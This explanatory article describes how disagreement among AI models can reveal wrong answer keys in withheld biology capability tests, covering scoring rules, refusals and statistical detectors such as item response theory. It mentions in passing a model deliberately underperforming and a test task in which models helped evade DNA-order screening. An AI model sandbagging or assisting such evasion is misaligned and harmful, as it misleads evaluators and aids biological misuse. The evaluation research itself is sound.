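# Using AI model disagreement to find wrong answer keys in withheld biology tests

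## Withheld biology tests and their answer keys

A withheld biology test is a set of questions that its owner shares only with approved evaluators, because the questions and answers could teach hazardous skills. AI developers and outside organisations that test models before release use these tests to estimate how much a model could help someone misuse biology. The owner's answer key probably contains a few errors, as the keys to most long exams do. One easy way to find them is to look at the questions on which the strongest AI models agree with one another but disagree with the key. Unlike on a public test, few people can then check who is right, and the models may disagree with the key only because they lack the skill being tested.

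SecureBio, a non-profit that built a virology test, mentions a few cases in its post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. The test questions are secret, so the following example is invented and concerns a harmless virus.

A biology test question might describe a student who mixes bacteriophage (a virus that infects only bacteria) with a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, stirs the mixture into warm soft agar and pours it over a plate. The next morning the plate is clear, without the cloudy layer of bacteria that should cover it, and the question asks for the most likely cause. Five strong models from different developers all answer that there was so much phage that it killed every bacterium. According to the test owner's answer key, the agar was too hot and killed the bacteria first. Either would leave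 a clear plate. If the question mentions that the agar came straight out of a boiling water bath, the models missed a clue that most people with bench experience would catch. If it doesn't, the specialist who wrote the answer may have been thinking of a problem particular to one laboratory, or the models may have drawn on papers that the specialist never read and that settle the question.

An item is one question in a test, together with its answer options or grading rubric. The answer key, or key, is the answer that the test's owner counts as correct for that item. For free-text items, the rubric serves as the key by listing what a good answer must contain and which errors disqualify it. A key is wrong if it differs from the answer that well-informed experts would agree on after full review.

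### The four SecureBio tests

SecureBio's main test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research (just under six on average), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322 items, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Each describes an experiment, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential, meaning that the same skill can be used for vaccine research or misuse. It leaves out general molecular biology and a small portion of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous even for a secret test. VCT-v2, a July 2026 revision, has 279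 items.

VCT mostly uses multiple-response items. To get credit, the test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones from a list of four to ten.

SecureBio modelled two text-only, multiple-response tests on VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open-weight model from Reflection AI, describes the versions that the company used. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 items, developed and validated by subject-matter experts, on laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 items, written and reviewed by PhD-level specialists, on routine laboratory work such as getting bacteria to take up DNA.

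World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 items, grouped into 46 research scenarios, and asks for free-text answers that draw on knowledge only a handful of specialists have. Experts wrote a rubric for each item. When Reflection AI ran the test, three AI models graded each answer against the rubric and decided by majority vote whether it passed. A disputed result on WCB can therefore come from a bad rubric or from incorrect grading against a good one, whereas on the other three tests the answer key is the only possible source of error on the owner's side.

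In *SecureBio AI*, a review of SecureBio's previous year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe WCB, MBCT and HPCT as non-public and report that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several frontier laboratories. They also mention a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and a part in a contract to deliver biology evaluations to the EU's AI Office. SecureBio has published the method for VCT and a paper on the results. Outsiders can see the scores, which SecureBio posts on a public dashboard covering nine model companies and more than three years.

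The case for secrecy is clearest for HPCT. One item with its key amounts to a small piece of expert advice about handling a dangerous pathogen, and a hundred of them would make a decent troubleshooting guide. VCT is less sensitive because it covers standard techniques that are used daily for beneficial work, but publication would still ruin it as a test. SecureBio included only items whose answers could not be found through a web search. Posting the items would make their answers searchable the same day, and the text would soon end up in the data developers use to train new models.

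That argument applies to the test items, but not to everything that developers withhold. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) analyse eight companies' practices. They accept that hazard explains part of the withholding but doubt that it explains all of it, because companies also leave out harmless and important details, such as how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's best performance.

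### What a key on laboratory work records

Anyone can check that 17 times 24 is 408 by recalculating, but properly checking why a particular cell culture died would require repeating the experiment with the same cells and reagents, then varying the suspected cause. Answer keys for practical laboratory work usually rest on weaker evidence. SecureBio acknowledges that each VCT scenario represents "a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem".

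Consensus among specialists is usually good evidence. But peer review of a key mainly tests whether colleagues agree, and colleagues can share a habit that none of them has tested. Advice that is right for one cell line can be wrong for another. An author may also assume a condition that the text doesn't state, so the key fits the experiment the author had in mind but is wrong for the one described.

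Multiple-response items are more prone to key errors because the key must mark several statements correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that the test's owner has a 98% chance of marking any one statement correctly and that errors are independent. The full key for a six-statement item would then be correct about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). More than one item in ten would have at least one wrong mark, which is enough to fail a perfect answer under all-or-nothing scoring.

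The expert baseline, which is human specialists' score on the same items, gives some indication of how contestable the actual keys are. Virologists averaged 22.1% on sets of VCT items that SecureBio had matched to their declared areas of expertise. SecureBio interprets this to mean that a single expert is worse than expected at finding the expert consensus, while leading models are good at it because their training text holds the pooled opinion of the whole field. This may well be right, but hard items under a strict scoring rule could also produce a low score, as could keys that competent people dispute. The average alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

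There is decent evidence that most of the keys are sound, though, so the worry is about a minority of items. A question with four statements has 15 possible non-empty selections, and one with ten has more than a thousand, so blind guessing rarely matches the key. Models now match well over half of the keys exactly, which would be unlikely if the keys just reflected their authors' quirks.

The baseline also comes from virologists working alone, while each key had an author, reviewers and editors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has funded work by SecureBio to compare AI models with a group of experts working together. That looks like a fairer comparison, since a group produced each key.

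### Current scores and what developers do with them

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on VCT. The model scored 52.0%, against the expert average of 22.1%, and beat every specialist who had taken the test. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 43.8% the year before, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

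The newest figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored about 61% on both VCT and VCT-v2, excluding items it refused to answer. That is roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline on SecureBio's chart is now 21.6%. The new model also improved modestly on HPCT but scored lower on MBCT and WCB. For those two tests, the table below gives the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The expert figures for the three newer tests are upper bounds, because SecureBio states only that a given score exceeds the experts' score.

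| Test | Experts | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Later OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% (average) | 52.0% | about 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| HPCT | median below 31% | 64.7% | – |
| MBCT | median below 33% | 56.2% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| WCB | average below 14% | 53.2% | about 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

These numbers are less exact than they look. SecureBio puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5 on WCB, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5, but the April version had 53.2%. A different version of the model or different settings might explain the gap. The test items can differ too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports and finds that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's on o3 both used an early variant of VCT with slightly different questions. Google also left out the human baseline.

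At this level, a few wrong keys hardly matter for the comparison with human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scores nearly three times the expert baseline on VCT, and correcting ten keys would not change the conclusion that it outperforms them. Wrong keys matter more for comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor are three points apart on VCT, which is about ten of the 322 items. On HPCT, a single item is worth a full percentage point. Reflection AI ran that test on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the top five scored within one point of each other.

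Developers do use comparisons of this sort to make decisions. Reflection AI's model, Beam, came first on HPCT with 61%, about 30 points above the human reference. The company still rated its biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models, and released it. Its reasons included rivals' scores of 60% and above, tests of whether Beam refuses dangerous requests, and a small trial with 20 novices in which neither Beam nor a rival model gave material help.

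OpenAI had gone through a similar exercise a year earlier. Its Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold in biology for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and had it take all four SecureBio tests. On average, it did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, and about three to five points better than a browsing-enabled version of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available. These results and OpenAI's own tests contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. A cluster of wrong keys could hide part of a gap this small or, less plausibly, create it.

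Question-and-answer scores seldom trigger a particular safeguard by themselves. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but they came from a task in which the model had to help evade the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of those requests, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. Knowledge scores help developers judge earlier on whether a model knows enough to justify strong safeguards. Anthropic had to make that decision for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It switched on its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to build biological or similar weapons.

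Ho and Berg think that Anthropic was largely justified. They argue that a low score on a biology test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because a written test leaves out equipment, manual skill and much else needed to turn knowledge into a weapon. Mueller and Donoughe likewise call it an open question how scores translate into real-world risk. If low scores are the more informative ones, wrong keys do harm by making them less reliable. When a key marks a model's right answer as wrong, the score drops, the model looks safer than it is, and its developer has less reason to pay for safeguards.

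## What it means for a strong model to disagree with the key

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, missing about 155 of the 322 items in an average run, and SecureBio saw no refusals in those runs. Most of the misses are probably the model's mistakes, so anyone looking for wrong keys needs a stricter criterion than a wrong answer. If SecureBio doubted the key after every miss, it would have to send nearly half the test back to virologists.

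Disagreement is a stable pattern in which strong models, meaning those that do well on the rest of the test, give a substantive answer other than the key. A substantive answer selects an option or makes a claim about the biology, so refusals and blank output do not count. A single differing answer from one model does not count either. A checker compares the key with the answers from a panel of models, and has more reason to review the key as a model repeats its answer and as others on the panel give the same one.

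### Repeated runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. SecureBio therefore runs each model at least ten times and reports the average, with a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on VCT. That margin describes only the total score. A model would score 52% whether it missed the same 155 items in every run or a different 155 each time, but only repeated misses on the same items would help a checker look for wrong answer keys.

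Reflection AI ran Beam and its rivals three times each, which is rather few for this purpose. A model that picks the wrong option B on an item half the time will still pick it in all three runs one time in eight. A model that picks B 80% of the time will do so in all three runs only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), so requiring three out of three misses many settled answers. With ten runs and a threshold of seven, the 80% model passes 88% of the time and the 50% model 17%. Raising the threshold to nine cuts the 50% model's pass rate to 1%, but the 80% model then passes only 38% of the time.

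SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. It counted a model as refusing a prompt if the model refused in at least seven of ten runs. By that standard, all 52 models tested refused the same 10 of the 398 high-risk prompts. Requiring a refusal in all ten runs reduced that number to four. The number of test questions a checker flags for expert re-review could change just as sharply with the choice of threshold.

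Repeat runs are of little use if the randomness is switched off. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with three others on VCT, MBCT and HPCT, and one of the three, Llama 4 Maverick, was run at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters each choice of word, and at zero a model produces nearly the same output every time, so ten identical answers are about as informative as one. Shuffling the answer options between runs would be a better check, because it would at least expose a model that tends to pick the second option regardless of its content.

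### Convergence and scatter

A model can make the same mistake no matter how many times it is run, so checkers also compare models with one another. The comparison works best if every model gets the same prompt and similar settings, as on SecureBio's dashboard. Which wrong answer each model gives also matters.

Suppose ten models answer two questions with options A to D, and the key is C for both. On a question about bread dough that failed to rise, eight models choose B and two choose C. On a question about yoghurt that failed to set, three choose A, three choose B, two choose D and two choose C. The questions look equally hard because the models score 20% on each, but only the dough question gives an expert a single leading alternative to weigh against the key. Scattered answers like those to the yoghurt question usually mean that the models are guessing. They can also come from a vaguely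 worded question, so they are more a reason to reread the question than to doubt the key.

If eight models guessed at random among three wrong options, they would all pick the same one only about once in 2,000 tries, so the models' agreement on the dough item is unlikely to be luck. The key could still be right, because question writers deliberately include wrong options that look right, and models trained on much the same text may pick the same one.

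Stanford AI Lab searches for flawed questions with statistical detectors that need only a table with a 1 for every correct answer and a 0 for every incorrect one. The dough and yoghurt items could look identical in such a table, so a record of right and wrong answers is not enough to distinguish them.

### Refusals

On VCT, HPCT and MBCT, Reflection AI scored any response that did not exactly match the key as wrong and did not count refusals separately. It advises readers to consider HPCT accuracy alongside refusal rates but publishes no refusal rates for that test. On WCB, where it did count refusals separately, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding those refusals raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. Only one of the 13 models refused more often on WCB, so refusals distort the scores of open-weight models only slightly there. The distortion may be larger on HPCT, which deals with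 more dangerous material.

Closed models can refuse far more. SecureBio publishes refusal-corrected scores, which cover only the items a model answered. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of HPCT and over half of MBCT, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT items they answered. Under Reflection AI's rule, Opus 4 would have scored below 10% on HPCT, compared with 64.7% for GPT-5.5. A checker who looked only at right and wrong would have counted Opus 4 as disagreeing with the key on more than 90 of the 100 items.

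The corrected scores also need care. Opus 4's score on HPCT, for example, rests on the equivalent of fewer than ten items, which may have been easy ones. When looking for wrong keys, it makes sense to leave refusals out of the count. If three of eight models refuse an item and four of the other five give the same answer, the agreement is four out of five.

When results are recorded only as ones and zeros, refusals can look just like a shared objection to the key. Marshall and colleagues found that cautious models tend to refuse nearly everything that less cautious models refuse, plus more. If the same is true of test items, a panel of cautious models would fail the same items run after run.

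Answers collected in different weeks can also differ even though the model's knowledge of biology is the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless and borderline prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later. SecureBio attributes the change to the developer's filters, which sit outside the model.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by using a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, which SecureBio requests from developers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" variant, which SecureBio describes as having no learned refusals.

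Partial refusals are harder to detect. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at a task on evading DNA screening, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On a multiple-response item, a model that is partly refusing might select only the statements that seem harmless, which would look like an ordinary wrong answer.

### Cut-off, unreadable and misgraded answers

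Evaluators also classify blank responses differently. Marshall and colleagues count an empty answer as a refusal if they cannot recover any of the model's reasoning either. On WCB, Reflection AI counts only an explicit statement of unwillingness as a refusal. A blank response is not an answer under either rule, so it should not be compared with the key.

A length limit can also cut off a model's answer. Reflection AI allowed each model 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call and gave no credit if the output stopped before the answer. Models tend to write more when a question is hard, so cut-offs probably cluster on the same difficult items across models and are easy to mistake for shared disagreement with the key.

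Formatting faults can also make a model appear to disagree with the key. Reflection AI's prompts asked for the word "ANSWER" followed by a placeholder for the chosen letters, and the placeholder began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, which caused the scoring software to treat clear selections as missing. Reflection AI fixed this by removing the sign from every model's output before scoring. Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's own coding model occasionally gave badly formatted multiple-choice answers, so Meta used another language model to extract the final choices. A checker can often distinguish a formatting fault from a wrong key by looking at the whole table of results, because a formatting fault usually makes one model fail on many items, while a wrong key makes many models fail on the same item.

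Graders of free-text answers also make mistakes. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". The lab's reviewers checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged about 30 invalid. Of these, about 28 (93.3%) had grading faults and one (3.3%) had a wrong key, so a checker who blamed the key each time would have been right about once in thirty. The share of grading faults should be much lower on a test where the software only compares answer letters, but WCB is not such a test.

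Grading can also hide a model's disagreement with the key on WCB. Reflection AI's three grading models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B) were among the 13 models it tested. They were given the expert rubric, but a grader that would give the same answer as the tested model might still pass that answer when it should fail under the rubric. Someone with access to the rubrics would have to read a sample of passed and failed answers to find out how often this happens.

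A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case its wrong answers would be no evidence against the key.

### Comparing statements instead of whole items

Reflection AI writes the all-or-nothing rule for multiple-response items, which it calls exact match, as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of items, Sᵢ is the set of statements marked correct in the key for item i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selects. The term after the summation sign equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a model that misjudges one of seven statements scores 0 on that item, the same as if it had misjudged all seven.

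This rule makes models look further from the key than they are. On Meta's private test of biology knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on single-answer questions and 42.2% on multiple-response ones, though the two sets of questions differed and may not have been equally hard. Suppose, roughly, that every VCT item had seven statements and that a model's errors were independent. GPT-5.5's 52% would then correspond to getting about 91% of individual statements right (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52), and most of the items it failed would have only one wrong statement.

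Errors in the key add up in the same way, as in the earlier six-statement example. At the same 2% error rate per statement, about 13% of seven-statement items and 18% of ten-statement items would contain at least one error. On a test with 100 seven-statement items, the key would have about 14 errors among 700 statements, spread over about 13 items. This again assumes that errors are independent. An author who misunderstands one point may well mark two or three related statements wrongly, and the same 14 errors would then fall in fewer items.

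If a checker flags the whole item, an expert has to work out which of its seven statements is in dispute. Comparing whole answers can also miss the dispute. In an invented example, five models answer an item about a culture of baker's yeast that stopped growing. They select ACDF, ADF, ACDFG, CDF and ABCDF, and the key is ACF.

| Statement | Key | Models that select it |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 4 of 5 |
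| B | incorrect | 1 of 5 |
| C | correct | 4 of 5 |
| D | incorrect | 5 of 5 |
| E | incorrect | 0 of 5 |
| F | correct | 5 of 5 |
| G | incorrect | 1 of 5 |

All five models select D, which the key omits. Their five answers are all different and all marked wrong, but at most one model departs from the key on any other statement, so an expert would need to check only whether D is correct.

Cases like this should be common. Suppose five models all select D against the key, and each judges any other statement correctly 91% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will submit identical selections only about 6% of the time (0.91³⁰). Real models share some errors, so the true figure is probably higher, but whole-item comparison would still miss a lot of agreement.

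The drawback is a higher risk of false alarms. A statement is either selected or not, so models that get it wrong all give the same wrong answer. Five models guessing at random would all disagree with the key on a given statement one time in 32. If they were guessing on 70 of the 700 statements, they would unanimously dispute the key on about two by chance. Repeated runs remove most of these disputes, because a model that is guessing will rarely make the same choice in nine out of ten runs.

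Disagreement is somewhat weaker evidence against the key when models omit a statement marked correct than when they select one marked incorrect, even if every model on the panel makes the same omission. Selecting a statement amounts to claiming that it is true, but a model may omit a statement because it missed it or answered cautiously, as well as because it classified it as false.

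## Statistical methods for finding suspect keys from model answers

A checker can compare five models' answers to one item by eye. With dozens of models and hundreds of items, it is easier to use a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 means the model's answer matches the key and 0 means it doesn't. On a multiple-response test, each column can represent a single statement instead. The methods below score every column, and experts then re-review the items with the most suspicious scores.

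Refusals and cut-off answers stay blank in this table. If an item looks suspicious, the checker goes back to the raw answers to see whether the models agreed on one alternative to the keyed answer.

### Counting misses

The crudest score is the share of models that miss an item. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, describes a version of this check on three short exams, in which reviewers manually checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the other two exams. The other questions that almost no model answered correctly were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the models could not see.

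Weak models miss hard items whether or not the key is right, so a panel with many weak models puts hard items at the top of the list. Top-ten disagreement avoids this by counting only misses among the ten best models. It is almost as easy to compute, but the cut-off at ten is arbitrary, and many items tie because the count has only eleven possible values. It also gives the same score to an item with a wrong key and to one so hard that only the best model gets it right.

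### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from human testing, uses the whole table. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together, assuming that the chance of a correct answer changes smoothly with ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, base their detector on the four-parameter version:

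P(yᵢₘ = 1) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

- P(yᵢₘ = 1) is the probability that model m matches the key on item i.
- θₘ is the model's ability, on a scale where the panel has an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.
- bᵢ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its floor and its ceiling.
- aᵢ is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the curve changes around that point.
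- cᵢ is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the key. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, but a tempting wrong option can pull it lower.
- dᵢ is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical item has a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 1, a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1. An average model (θ = 0) matches the key 39% of the time and a very strong one (θ = 2) 86% of the time. If the ceiling drops to 0.3 and the other parameters stay the same, the very strong model matches the key only 29% of the time, and even a more able model could not exceed 30%.

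A hard item with a correct key should have a high difficulty and a ceiling near 1, because better models do better on it. A wrong key should lower the ceiling, but a low ceiling can also mean that the question has no single best answer or is too hard even for the best models on the panel.

Wrong keys could distort the ability estimates, so Land and Bikel fit the model in two stages. They first estimate abilities from the 16,300 items on which stronger models clearly tend to do better. Then they hold those abilities fixed and fit each item separately, including the ones they had set aside.

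### The forced-ceiling test

Items are hard to rank by their estimated ceiling because the estimates bunch up at the extremes. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999. The fitting software can also return a poor solution. One mislabelled item got a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, even though strong models matched its key less often than weak ones did.

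They therefore fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. In the first fit, the curve can only rise with ability or stay flat. In the second, it can only fall or stay flat. The item's score is the difference in how well the two curves fit:

Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(dᵢ = 0) − ℓᵢ(dᵢ = 1)

Here ℓᵢ is the average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to each model's actual result, averaged over the panel. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. A positive Δℓᵢ means that the falling curve fits better, so stronger models are less likely to match the key.

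In this invented example, 30 models answer two four-option items. The models form three groups of ten, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1. The first item, about cheese that failed to set, is hard but has a correct key. The second, about sauerkraut that went soft, has a wrong key that weaker models are also prone to choosing.

| | Weak group | Middle group | Strong group | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
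| Cheese: models matching the key | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | |
| Best rising curve | 20% | 20% | 50% | −0.565 |
| Best falling curve | 30% | 30% | 30% | −0.611 |
| Sauerkraut: models matching the key | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | |
| Best rising curve | 30% | 30% | 30% | −0.611 |
| Best falling curve | 50% | 30% | 10% | −0.543 |

Nine of the 30 models match the key on both the cheese item and the sauerkraut item, so a count of all misses cannot separate the two. The forced-ceiling test gives the cheese item −0.046 and the sauerkraut item +0.068, and only the sauerkraut item would go to an expert.

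Top-ten disagreement would also separate the two items, with five misses for the cheese item and nine for the other. But if the cheese item were so hard that only one strong model matched the key, both items would have nine misses among the top ten, and this measure could not separate them. The cheese item's forced-ceiling score would still be negative (−0.038) because its only success came from a strong model.

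If no model matches the key, a flat line at zero fits perfectly under either ceiling, so the test can't distinguish between them. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed the 27 items that every generative model had missed and read them separately. They judged that 22 had a wrong label and five were a matter of taste. Unanimous misses don't always mean the key is wrong, though. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) gave a panel of models 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. All 29 models in their final analysis missed the same 85, which the researchers attributed to extreme difficulty. A checker has to review unanimous misses separately, and a hard biology test could have many of them.

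### Land and Bikel's results

Land and Bikel ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026 on 20,986 items from seven public benchmarks. They left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers nearly duplicated another's. The table gives the precision of three detectors, the share of each detector's top-ranked items that had a problem. The first two columns count only wrong labels and leave out items classed as "subjective", where either answer is defensible. The last column counts both kinds and covers the top 874 items, the number with a positive forced-ceiling score.

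| Detector | Top 100 | Top 200 | Top 874, with subjective items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling test | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Top-ten disagreement | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Overall disagreement | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

The top 200 items ranked by the forced-ceiling test include 190 wrong labels, compared with 183 for top-ten disagreement and 147 for overall disagreement. Most of the improvement comes from ignoring weak models, which requires no curve fitting. The forced-ceiling test finds only seven more, and that advantage depends on a large panel. When Land and Bikel cut the panel to seven models, closer to the number a withheld test might get, the forced-ceiling test's precision in the top 100 fell to 71%, below the 75% for counting misses.

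The method also misses many faulty items. About 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 550, had a wrong label or were subjective, compared with about 700 of the flagged items.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel cannot tell which. If a model kept matching keys on a withheld test that other strong models rejected, that would be a reason to look for a leak.

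### What the 95% covers

Land and Bikel could not have people check about 20,000 items, so they used GPT-5.4 to decide which labels were wrong. It read arguments from up to three models for the benchmark's answer and from up to three for the leading alternative, then classified the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Because GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model, it probably shares any mistaken belief that strong models have in common. It would then call a correct label wrong, and the detector's false alarm would be counted as a success.

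Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, which rules out a direct effect of its own answers but not a bias it shares with the other models. Land and Bikel also read every item with a score above 0.05, except those from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written, graduate-level science questions. They found GPT-5.4 generally good at spotting faults, though it sometimes endorsed the benchmark's answer when "subjective" would have been more accurate. Their reading is decent support for the results on ordinary questions, where a careful reader can tell which answer is right.

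By Land and Bikel's counts for each part of the data, about 70% of the items ask which of two or more responses is better, as do 842 of the 874 flagged items. Many of the faults came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark. In one group of chat questions, the builders had shortened the "better" response, sometimes to a single sentence, so a one-line summary of a dish could be labeled better than a full recipe. The test flagged 32% of that group. The virologists who wrote VCT's keys followed no such rule, so wrong keys are probably much rarer there, and a larger share of an equally accurate detector's flags would be false alarms.

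Some of the faults could occur in a biology test. One flagged question, which originally had four options, asks how viruses most often kill cells. Its key is that they trigger the cell's self-destruct programme. A later benchmark expanded the list to ten options, and a language model supplied the new option that the cell bursts. Textbooks support that answer about as well as the key, so the key was no longer clearly the only right answer.

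GPQA Diamond is the closest thing in the study to a withheld biology test. Two independent experts had to answer each question correctly before it could enter the set. Land and Bikel included 165 of these items and assumed that every key was correct, because people outside the field can't reliably judge them. Six items had a positive score, including one in the top 200, and all six were therefore counted as false alarms. At least two concern biology. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess, while stronger ones converged on one plausible alternative. That alternative may be a good distractor or the correct answer. Nobody checked, so the precision on GPQA could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the 95% precision is a poor guide to how often a flagged key on VCT or HPCT would be wrong.

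### Correlations between items

Truong, Tu and colleagues developed the Stanford AI Lab detectors mentioned earlier. Their paper, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), starts from the common practice of reporting a model's average score as a summary of its performance. If that score captures everything the test can reveal about a model's ability, they prove, then one underlying ability drives all the results. Every item must also follow the Rasch model, a simpler form of IRT in which items differ only in difficulty:

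P(Xᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the ability of model i and zⱼ is the difficulty of item j. A stronger model then has a better chance on every item. If the chances of success on two items both rise with the same ability, scores on those items cannot be negatively correlated across models. A wrong key can make an item's correlation with the others negative, because models that do well on the other items are marked wrong on it.

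Truong and colleagues look for this reversal with three statistics. Item-total correlation measures whether the models that match the key on one item also have high total scores. In the invented example, using the three ability groups in place of total scores, it is +0.27 for the cheese item and −0.36 for the sauerkraut item. Tetrachoric correlation compares two items at a time. It treats each 1 or 0 as showing whether a hidden continuous score passed a threshold, and estimates how strongly the two items' hidden scores correlate. The researchers average it over all pairs that include the item being checked. The scalability coefficient compares an item's associations with all the other items to what chance would produce.

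Human reviewers checked the 50 questions that tetrachoric correlation ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals were among the reviewers for the three medical sets. In the benchmark with the highest share of confirmed faults, reviewers found faults in 42 of the 50 questions (84%). Human judgments make this better evidence than labels from GPT-5.4, but the 84% includes ambiguous wording and grading faults, so the share with a wrong key may be much lower. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, none of the three statistics found all 88, and each flagged a different set.

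Using the links between items seems to matter more than the choice of statistic. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compared many detectors on three AI benchmarks with known bad items. They measured how often each detector ranked a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one, so 50% is chance level. IRT difficulty alone scored 67–76%. An item's average ordinary correlation with the other items scored 87–89%. Their own measure, which uses the best-fitting rising curve from one item to another, scored 86–91%.

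### Tests that measure several abilities

Troubleshooting in a laboratory may draw on more than one ability. A model can know the literature well and still be poor at working out why a plate is clear. Truong and colleagues extend their analysis to this case by giving each item a weight for every ability. To a first approximation, the correlation between items j and k then has the same sign as

λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

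where λⱼ and λₖ are the two items' lists of weights and Σ describes how the abilities vary, separately and together, across the panel.

Suppose there are two abilities, book knowledge and bench sense, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between them. A pure book item has weights (1, 0) and a pure bench item has weights (0, 1), so the expression equals ρ. If well-read models also tend to have good bench sense, the two items correlate positively and neither looks suspicious. But suppose well-read models are more likely to fall for a tempting textbook answer on a bench item, giving it weights (−0.5, 1). The expression for this item and the book item is then ρ − 0.5, which is negative whenever ρ is below 0.5. On a test consisting mostly of book items, the bench item would look wrongly keyed even though its key is right. An owner who wants to measure practical skill has good reason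 to keep it.

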